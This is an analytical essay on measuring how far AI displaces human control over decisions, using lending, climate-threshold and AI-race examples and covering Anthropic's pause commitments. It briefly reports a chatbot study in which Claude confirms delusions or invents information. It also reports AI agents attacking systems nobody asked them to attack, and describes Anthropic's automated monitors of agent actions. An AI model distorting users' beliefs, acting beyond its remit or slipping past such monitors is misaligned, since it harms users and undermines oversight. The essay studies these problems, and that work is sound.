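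The share of decisions made by AI is the closest measure of how much control people still have, and some companies publish similar figures. Upstart, for example, reports that 91% of its loans involve no human. But it is hard to decide what counts as one decision. Suppose a lender's model decides 100,000 applications in a year, while the board makes a single decision about the highest default rate it will accept. AI has then made 99.999% of the decisions, but the board may still be in control if it understands what its limit does and can change it. Kulveit and colleagues would count only "major" decisions, which helps, but small decisions can add up to a major one. If the model gives every seasonal business a lower score, a town may lose its ice-cream shops even though no single refusal matters much.

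People's control also depends on which part of a decision they hand over. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which the company's model Claude writes software. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better, so heavy delegation can be a sign of expertise rather than of giving up control.

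Other studies suggest that people delegate important work too. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations, in more than half of which people delegated consequential tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that people using its chat site collaborated with Claude slightly more often than they handed over a whole task, while businesses that connected their own software to the model mostly used it to automate tasks. All of this evidence comes from users of one company's products.

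There is less evidence from workplaces. An April 2026 report by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) covered more than 20 companies in four industry groups, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*. Where these companies applied AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The researchers found no consistent change in the skills the work required. The shift to supervision could mean that workers gained control, or that they now oversee more than they can properly check, and a job description that lists supervision would fit either case.

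There seems to be no public data series on unsupervised AI spending, and it would be hard to define one. For example, a lender's AI model commits money whenever it approves a loan. If the lender adds one officer who clicks "approve", all that spending becomes supervised on paper.

How closely Anthropic's AI agents are supervised depends on whether checks by software count, because software checks nearly everything they do and people review very little of it. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on measurements that Anthropic published in September, describes two automated systems. One checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. The other looks at finished work and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. The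 low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous, or that the system misses it when they do. Planting some dangerous actions and counting how many the system blocks would help show which is true.

### Political indicators

Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of whether people can understand the law. Researchers could easily count words and cross-references in laws going back centuries. But tax codes confused people long before AI. A two-page law can also give an agency wide discretion, which it then exercises through a model that nobody outside can examine. And AI might make a long law easier to follow by explaining it. A sudden rise in complexity after a parliament starts drafting with AI would be more informative than a high level by itself.

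In policing and courts, how often officials overrule an AI model when it is wrong is a better measure of human control than the number of AI systems in use. The number of systems is easier to count, and US federal agencies publish inventories, but a court that uses AI to transcribe hearings would add as much to the total as one that uses it to recommend sentences. In courts, appeals give researchers an independent but imperfect check on which decisions were mistaken.

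The theory that states treat people well because they need them suggests two more indicators: the share of government revenue that comes from taxing people's work, and the number of people a state needs to staff its army, police and offices. Governments already publish much of this data. These figures would measure implicit control, which most of the other political indicators miss. They would need careful interpretation because they can fall for other reasons, such as a government cutting its army after making peace.

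Kulveit and colleagues admit they don't know where the tipping points are. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence. The second gap is serious because most of the indicators above would rise in either case.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Kulveit and colleagues also want to track culture, including how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied something close to this in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer site from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

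They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or they might be short of time and ask the AI to write their public comment, which then fails to express what they think.

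A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- Reality distortion is severe if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion or invents information.
- Value judgment distortion is severe if the user systematically hands moral judgments to the AI.
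- Action distortion is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. On a test set that people had also rated, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings came within one level of the human rating. Agreement within one level is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, and the paper warns against treating its rates as precise.

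Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. The study counts this vulnerability as a factor that raises the risk of disempowerment, not as disempowerment itself.

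The combined rate of moderate and severe potential varied widely by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on one, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of actual value judgment distortion. They think their figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not tell it so. Even low rates can affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000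 would carry severe potential for reality distortion.

Users seemed to like conversations with the potential for disempowerment. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Competition for users would give a company a reason to train its model simply to please them, which might make the problem worse. When researchers selected the answers scored highest by one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training, the rate of disempowering answers barely changed. In over 500,000 rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why, partly because different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings.

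Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations with one company's model, and they distinguish situational disempowerment from the "more permanent, structural, and pervasive" kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone can see the world accurately, know what they value and act on it, and still have little influence over society. Sharma and colleagues also offer an untested hypothesis about how the two kinds are connected. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone, and if the people in those teams are situationally disempowered, important work may drift away from human values.

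Such a study would barely detect the lender's problem. When a manager asks Claude to help write the software that replaces loan officers, the conversation is technical, and the manager probably has the facts right and isn't in distress. Software development had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential in the study, but it is also where Anthropic has handed over the most work to AI.

### Code and research at Anthropic

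Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's October report on a securities filing by the company. Earlier in the year, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave a lower figure. At about the same time, The Decoder reported over 80% for production code, which runs in real products, and over 90% when scripts and experimental code were included. The difference between 80% and 90% may therefore reflect what was counted rather than growth. But the share has grown since early 2025, as it was in the low single digits before February of that year.

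The share of code written by Claude shows who typed it, but not how much control people have over it. The share would be the same for an engineer who decides what to build, reads the result and throws out half of it, and so has plenty of control, as for one who accepts everything and has almost none. The volume of code is hard to interpret too. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this didn't make research eight times as productive. Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but some colleagues at METR disagree.

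A second figure comes closer to measuring control. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company tried to measure how much of its AI research and development AI itself performs. It estimated that Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家 describes the method:

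1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, including messages on Slack, the workplace chat service.
2. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, of which 378 were the most specific.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks in each category.
4. A separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0, for no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leadership by AI, to 5, for full autonomy. At level 4, an AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

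No work reached level 5, but over 90% of it was at the level of collaboration or above. If much of the work was already just short of "AI leads", a modest improvement in Claude could explain the jump from under 1% to 26% within a few months, and so could slightly more lenient grading. The grader was Claude, so its errors may resemble those of the Claude model that did the investigating.

It still makes sense to watch the boundary between collaborating and leading. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the worry is that AI will start making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But the 26% could consist mainly of routine work, so it would be useful to measure separately who chooses the research directions and who can veto them.

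Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and plans to let outside evaluators check them. METR has already done one outside assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. This supports the view that Claude does much of the research, but it doesn't show who directs that work. Readers also can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that competition can also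 make control harder to measure.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends using several measures together because no single one tracks automation perfectly. Its suggestions include how researchers spend their time and how spending is split between capital and labour. A rise in Claude's share of research would be more reassuring if senior researchers were spending more hours examining its proposals than if they were spending fewer.

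### The reversal test

All these figures measure delegation, and people often delegate without losing control, as when a patient delegates an operation to a surgeon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who delegate to AI may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. One can check whether they have kept these by asking whether they can still reverse the decision to delegate, what they would lose by reversing it, and whether they have done so recently.

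**Can they reverse it?** The lender's board has the legal authority to restore human review, but it also needs people who know how to judge a loan, records they can read, and software that works without the model. These disappear at different speeds. A week after the change, the forty officers still remember the job and most would come back. After two years, some have retired and the others are out of practice. EconoTimes describes an August 2026 paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that prolonged automation may erode the skills people need to supervise it.

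The cost of restoring human review includes new staff, training, and lost business from customers who leave for a faster rival. This cost can grow even when the share of automated decisions stays the same. At Upstart, the share of loans made without human involvement didn't change over a year in which the number of those loans more than doubled. If every loan took equally long to review, restoring review would have required about 2.3 times as many people as a year earlier.

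A power that nobody has used for years may no longer work, but a lack of reversals, like a low rate of refusals, is weak evidence that people have lost control. A drill would be more informative. A lender that uses a model to decide loans, for example, could switch it off for one day every quarter, let people make that day's decisions, and record how many they finished and how good the decisions were. It would also be informative if the managers kept postponing the drill because they would lose too much business.

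A lender should apply the test to individual loans as well as to the whole system. A manager who can approve one bakery's application after the model rejects it may be unable to change how the model evaluates bakeries in general. At other companies, managers may be able to retrain the model at any time but never see an individual case.

The answers can also differ between one firm and a whole sector. A single lender may have the officers to restore review but decide against it because it would lose customers to rivals that hadn't restored it. If all the lenders did so at once, none would lose customers this way. Something similar may be true of AI research. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of development. If that means Claude would lead less of the work, then some of the delegation depends on what other companies do, and Anthropic might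 find it much easier to reverse that delegation together with them than alone.

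## Telling an incentive problem from an information problem

A lender that could bring back its loan officers but doesn't may have an information problem or an incentive problem. If it would still go without human review after learning everything relevant, with its rivals carrying on exactly as they do now, the problem is one of incentives.

### Ten firms

Suppose ten firms of the same size all use people to review their AI's decisions. A firm that drops review gains £3 million a year in saved wages and new customers. This is the removal gain, *g*. Each time a firm drops review, it also causes £10 million a year of harm, perhaps because the firms' models make the same mistakes and the resulting bad loans lower property prices. The harm falls evenly on the ten firms, so each loses £1 million a year, including the firm that dropped review. That firm's loss is its own share of the harm, *d*.

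| Other firms that have dropped review | Result for a firm that keeps review | Result for a firm that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 6 | −6 | −4 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

In every row, the firm is better off by 2 if it drops review, because it gains 3 and bears only 1 of the extra harm. Game theorists call this choice dominant because it is better whatever the firm's rivals do. But if all ten firms drop review, each ends up at 3 − 10 = −7, whereas each would have had 0 if they had all kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and all ten firms could study the table beforehand and still end up at −7.

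Two conditions produce this result:

- If *g* > *d*, dropping review pays for each firm, whatever the others do.
- If 10*d* > *g*, all ten firms are worse off when all of them drop it.

With *g* = 3, both conditions hold whenever *d* is between 0.3 and 3.

Good profits among the first few firms to drop review are no evidence that the rest can safely follow. The first firm to drop it makes a profit of 2. When a second follows, both make 1, and when a third follows, all three make 0. The firms that dropped review are worse off than at the start only once a fourth joins them.

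The example also leaves out harm to people outside the ten firms, such as the baker who can't get a loan. No firm bears that harm, so it isn't part of *d*, and dropping review may be bad for society even when it is good for all ten firms.

### When knowledge changes the decision

Suppose all ten firms had believed that dropping review did no harm, so that *d* was 0. Then an audit finds the true figure.

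- If *d* is 0.2, they carry on, and they are right to as far as their own interests go. Each ends up at 3 − 2 = 1.
- If *d* is 1, they also carry on, and each ends up at −7.
- If *d* is 4, each firm stops, even if the other nine don't, because it would be losing 4 to gain 3.

Only the firms in the last case had an information problem. In the middle case, the firms had overlooked a total harm of 100, but learning about it did not change their decisions. An audit affects a firm's decision only if it raises the firm's estimate of *d* from below *g* to above *g*.

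The audit might still lead a firm to lobby for a rule that binds all ten, since a firm that knows *d* is 1 also knows that such a rule would leave it 7 better off. A better explanation of the AI could also help if it made review cheaper and so lowered *g*.

A firm's incentive to drop review depends on how much of the harm it bears itself. In the example, a firm gains 3 for every 10 of harm it causes, so it keeps review if more than 30% of the harm falls on it. Suppose one lender had half the market, and harm fell on lenders in proportion to their size. It might gain 15 by dropping review and cause 50 of harm, but it would bear 25 of that itself, so it would keep review. It therefore helps to check what firms with few rivals do, because if a lender with no competitors also drops review, competition isn't the reason.

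### Fully informed firms that automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built an economic model with the same structure. Firms in one sector choose how many workers to replace with AI. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, so every firm in the sector sells less. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, but with ten firms it bears only a tenth of the sales lost as a result. If automating a task saves 3 and reduces the sector's sales by 10, and every task is equally easy to automate, the model reproduces the numbers above. Each firm replaces all its workers and ends up 7 worse off per task than if no firm had automated.

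Every firm in the model can see all of this in advance. Talking doesn't help them, because each firm still gains by automating even if they all agree that collective restraint would be more profitable.

If some tasks are harder to automate than others, firms stop before automating everything, but they still automate too much. In one illustration, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the sector's products. When there are very many firms, they automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profit. A monopolist would automate only the profit-maximising number, because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

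The model supports the claim that foresight isn't enough, but losses as bad as those in the example require unusual conditions. A laid-off worker can't cut spending by more than the lost wage, so the saving can be as small as three-tenths of the lost sales only if AI costs at least 70% of that wage. If AI were nearly free and easy to install, the owners as a group would gain by replacing everyone, although the workers would lose. Half of their income is also a lot for workers to spend in one sector, and few of a bank's borrowers are its former loan officers. For lenders, shared mistakes in pricing credit seem more likely to cause harm than lost customers.

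### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge among ten firms if they all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on without end. The contents of a notice become common knowledge if someone reads it out at a meeting of all ten, but not if each firm gets the same notice in a private letter, because no firm can then tell what the others have received.

The difference matters in a coordination game. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that in such a game, cooperating is in an actor's own interest provided that enough others cooperate. The ten firms would be in one if a firm gained from dropping review only when at least one other firm dropped it too, for example because a regulator would fine a lone firm the whole 3 it had gained but would not fine two or more. A firm that dropped review alone would then gain nothing and bear harm of 1, so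 it would rather keep review as long as the other nine did. But once any rival had dropped review, the firm would gain 3 by following and bear 1 more in harm, leaving it better off by 2. The firms could settle with everyone keeping review, at 0 each, or with nobody keeping it, at 3 − 10 = −7 each.

Fairly small doubts about one another could be enough to make all the firms drop review. A firm that keeps review is better off by 1 than if it dropped it when all nine rivals keep it too, and worse off by 2 otherwise. It will therefore keep review only if it thinks the chance that all nine will do so is more than two-thirds. If it thinks each rival is 95% likely to keep review, independently of the others, that chance is 63%, so it drops review. If it thinks each is 96% likely to, the chance is 69%, so it keeps review.

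Private letters telling each firm that all of them prefer to keep review might not remove these doubts, because a firm may still worry that a rival hasn't read its letter and will drop review out of fear. A public meeting works better, because every firm can promise in front of the others to keep review. The promises are believable, since no firm gains by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs.

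In the original example, the same meeting would achieve nothing. Each firm would gain 2 by breaking its promise, and the others would know this, so common knowledge would only make them surer that everyone was about to drop review. The promises might hold if the firms expected to meet again and to catch cheats.

The test is also incomplete for coordination games. Suppose all ten firms in the coordination version have already dropped review. A fully informed firm wouldn't restore it alone, so the test classifies this as an incentive problem, even though one public meeting might solve it. It helps to ask also whether the firm would keep review if it were certain that all the others would. If it would, reassurance may be enough. Otherwise, somebody has to change what the firm gains by dropping review or how much of the harm it bears.

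### Experiments with a catastrophic threshold

People usually describe climate negotiations as a prisoner's dilemma, since each country would like the others to cut emissions. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether a known danger point could turn the dilemma into a coordination game. They had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about the climate.

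Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15, eight out of ten groups reached the threshold. Another ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all of them reached it. In the remaining 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and none avoided the loss. Average contributions were slightly above 150 chips when students knew the threshold and below 80 when they didn't.

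Whether students kept their pledges also depended on whether they knew the threshold. When they knew it, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but when they didn't, more than three-quarters contributed less, although they had proposed higher targets for the group.

The reason is how much one more chip benefits the student who contributes it. If the threshold is 150 and nine students contribute 15 chips each, the tenth student's fifteenth chip costs €1 and saves that student €15. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student, plus the usual €0.05. The student would be paying €1 for a benefit of €0.20, even though the group as a whole would gain €2. This meets both conditions from the ten-firm example, because the chip costs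 more than the student's own benefit but less than the group's.

The same reasoning predicts how precisely people must know the threshold. A €1 chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with ten groups in each condition. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report the results in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

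| Where the threshold lies | What one more €1 chip is worth to the student who buys it | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, while narrowing it further to 10 saved four. If this carries over to real dangers, years of good research could improve everyone's understanding without changing anyone's behavior.

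Hurlstone and colleagues then asked whether precise knowledge still helps when it arrives late. They put 240 people in groups of six, gave each person $40 and let them contribute over ten rounds. Groups that contributed less than a threshold amount lost 90% of the money they had left. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups contributed that much. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30% did. Other groups started with that wide range and received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 barely helped, and 40% of those groups reached $120. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, 70% did. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70% and 30% could easily be due to chance, though the narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Only 20% of the groups that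 received it contributed $132, the amount that would have guaranteed they met the threshold.

A similar discovery could help the ten firms. Suppose they learned that the sector keeps enough experienced loan officers as long as six firms keep review, and that falling below six would cost each firm 20. If exactly six firms kept review, none of them would drop it, because it would lose 20 to gain 3. The firms might well fight over which four get to drop it. But nobody has located such a threshold for human control, and there may not be one. The students also played only once, for a few euros, against people who faced the same choices.

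### When knowing about rivals raises the danger

Information about rivals can increase the risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and if the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

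The teams all know how dangerous it is to cut safety. They may or may not know how capable they and their rivals are. Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1, so that each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The formulas then give these risks of disaster:

- 0 if neither team knows any capability, even its own;
- 1 in 3 if each team knows only its own;
- 5 in 12, or about 42%, if both teams know both.

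A team that doesn't know where it stands gains nothing by cutting safety, because the greater risk of failure cancels out the better chance of winning. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to have any chance of winning. If both teams know they are almost level, each cuts safety to get ahead, and the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows.

Full openness sometimes lowers the risk. If *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 1, the risk is about 56% when the two teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they know each other's. The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two in the first example, the risk is between 60% and 67% in all three cases.

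Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins and allowed for luck. In their model, a number they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In their main example, open information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. At 6, a state with a lead of 0.1, a tenth of the range of safety, wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, openness is safer because states that see a wide gap compete less, and states that are close have less to gain by cutting safety.

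They illustrate this with cases from history. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, when the US learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, by contrast, started a race into space by showing the US that it was closely behind. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it, but they show that a state can be badly wrong about its rivals.

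In this test, "taking the others' conduct as given" means what the others actually do, not what the actor fears they do. A government that races only because it overestimates how many missiles its rival has faces an information problem, which an accurate count might solve, but one that would race whatever the count faces an incentive problem. How hostile a government is to its rival probably affects which problem it has. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, for example, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

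Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness among AI developers, so we can't use these models to determine whether openness would help the developers. The models do give a reason to treat different kinds of information separately. If a company publishes how its AI system fails, rivals learn about the danger, which is different from learning where they stand in the race because the company has published how close it is to its next model.

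### The race for speed in financial trading

High-frequency trading firms use computers to trade shares and other assets faster than any person could. News that affects the whole US share market usually shows up first in the price of a futures contract traded in Aurora, near Chicago. Share prices in New Jersey follow a fraction of a second later. A firm that gets the Aurora price first can buy or sell shares in New Jersey before anyone updates their prices. Since the fastest firm wins however small its lead, firms have moved from fibre-optic cables to microwave links, and some have tried lasers.

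The sociologist Donald MacKenzie spent four years talking to high-frequency traders. His *Be grateful for drizzle* (2014) reports that a big firm's space in a single data centre can easily cost well over $1 million a year. A link that carried prices between two New Jersey exchanges in about a ten-thousandth of a second cost $7,500 a month. Traders told him that the main ways of spotting an opportunity were common knowledge across firms, because staff often move between them. This made speed more important, because when every firm spots the same opportunity, the fastest one gets it.

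People complained about the waste early on. Bookstaber (2009), in *arms race in high frequency trading*, called the contest a negative-sum game and thought that high-frequency trading would not last much longer. Mannix (2012), in *Races, Rushes, and Runs*, wrote that many participants and regulators felt its growth had become excessive, costly or unfair. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the problem to market design. Exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive, so traders can profit from being first by any margin.

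High-frequency traders continued to race each other. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used exchange records that include failed orders, which show the losers of each race as well as the winners. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and roughly $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide.

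A trading firm that had read this research would still buy the faster link, because its rivals have one and a slower firm loses the races. Budish and colleagues therefore proposed changing the market rather than explaining it better. Exchanges would collect orders and process them together in an auction, say every tenth of a second. A firm with a lead of ten millionths of a second would then benefit only from news that arrived in the last ten millionths of a second before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the time.

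The case is strong evidence that a known waste can continue for years, but it differs from the ten-firm example. Six firms accounted for over 80% of race wins and losses, and they may well make money from racing while other investors pay for it. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17%. It is also unclear whether the firms knew that everyone would be better off with slower computers or only sensed that something had gone wrong.

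### How the diagnosis can go wrong

Many cases involve both problems. Suppose that each time a firm drops review, five of the ten firms lose 4 each, because they lend in the towns where the bad loans pile up, and the other five lose 1 each. Before an audit, all ten firms drop review because they believe doing so costs them nothing. After the audit, the five exposed firms restore it and the other five don't. Each exposed firm ends up at −20, and each of the others at −2. An official who sees half the sector respond to the audit might order another one, but the remaining firms would learn nothing from it. Their incentives keep them from restoring review, and the firms that did restore it bear most of the harm.

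Competition can also keep firms ignorant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that racing encourages secrecy. If ten firms make honest but different estimates of *d*, the most optimistic will drop review first. The others may have evidence that would change its estimate, but they have commercial reasons not to share it.

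Wishful thinking makes an incentive problem look like ignorance. A manager whose bonus depends on dropping review has a reason to believe that the model catches everything the officers caught, and may believe it sincerely. Researchers have studied similar mistakes by states, which, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, tend to be too optimistic about their own chances in a conflict. In the ten-firm example, wishful thinking changes the decision only if the true *d* is above 3 and the manager puts it below 3. But it can mislead an investigator at any value of *d*, because the manager will say, truthfully, that the firm saw no danger.

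One way to tell is to watch how managers respond to evidence of harm. A manager who was only misinformed should change course, or at least want to know more, while one with a motive to continue may find fault with each new audit. It also helps to ask people who know the system but gain nothing from it, such as a former loan officer or an engineer at a company that doesn't lend. If they consistently estimate more harm than the managers do, more information probably won't be enough while the bonus stays the same.

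Firms can also misjudge the harm because it builds up slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates that a risk of 1% a month amounts to a risk of about 11% over a year. A firm that looks only at monthly losses might see no reason to pay for review.

A firm can also misjudge the gain. If it expects to gain 3 by dropping review, it may have forgotten the cost of new software, complaints and staff to fix the model's mistakes. If the true gain is 0.5 and *d* is 1, the firm is losing money, and it would stop if its accounts showed this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this kind of argument about states racing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because states may overestimate what the winner would get.

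The paper also argues that racing makes a state's opponents more likely to race, which is a problem for any test that assumes the others' conduct is fixed. In the ten-firm example, the first firm to drop review gets 2 if nobody copies it. If its move leads three rivals to drop review too, it gets −1. A firm that expected this would keep its officers, unless it thought those rivals were about to drop review anyway.

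## What companies and governments did after they saw the risk

Many people who build AI now say openly that they are in a dangerous race, so their companies' actions are a rough test of whether knowing about a danger restrains competitors. The test is rough because a company can blame competition for a choice it would have made anyway, to make money or because it didn't think the danger was serious.

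### Who understands the problem

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that competition strongly discourages any one developer or government from slowing down by itself. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the whole field, but didn't ask their own employers to slow down first.

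In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a slowdown too, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

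Chinese officials have seen similar warnings. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The essay didn't call for slowing down, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Meanwhile, Chinese developers talk openly about AI that improves itself, and one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

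Most of these warnings concern AI that escapes control or improves itself too fast. Far fewer people seem to have heard that AI could push people out of decisions without misbehaving. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced this idea, called gradual disempowerment, to a general audience in October 2026, and one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem". Judging by the headline, the editors expected the idea to be new to most readers. Engineers, executives and party theorists are also a poor sample of the public. So the cases below mostly show what well-informed companies do about a danger they have described themselves, and are much weaker evidence of what voters would do if they understood gradual disempowerment.

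### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of rules for itself, in 2023, and later changed it and explained why. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy set levels of AI capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, whatever its rivals did.

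Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will not commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

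What remains of the pause depends on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
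- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

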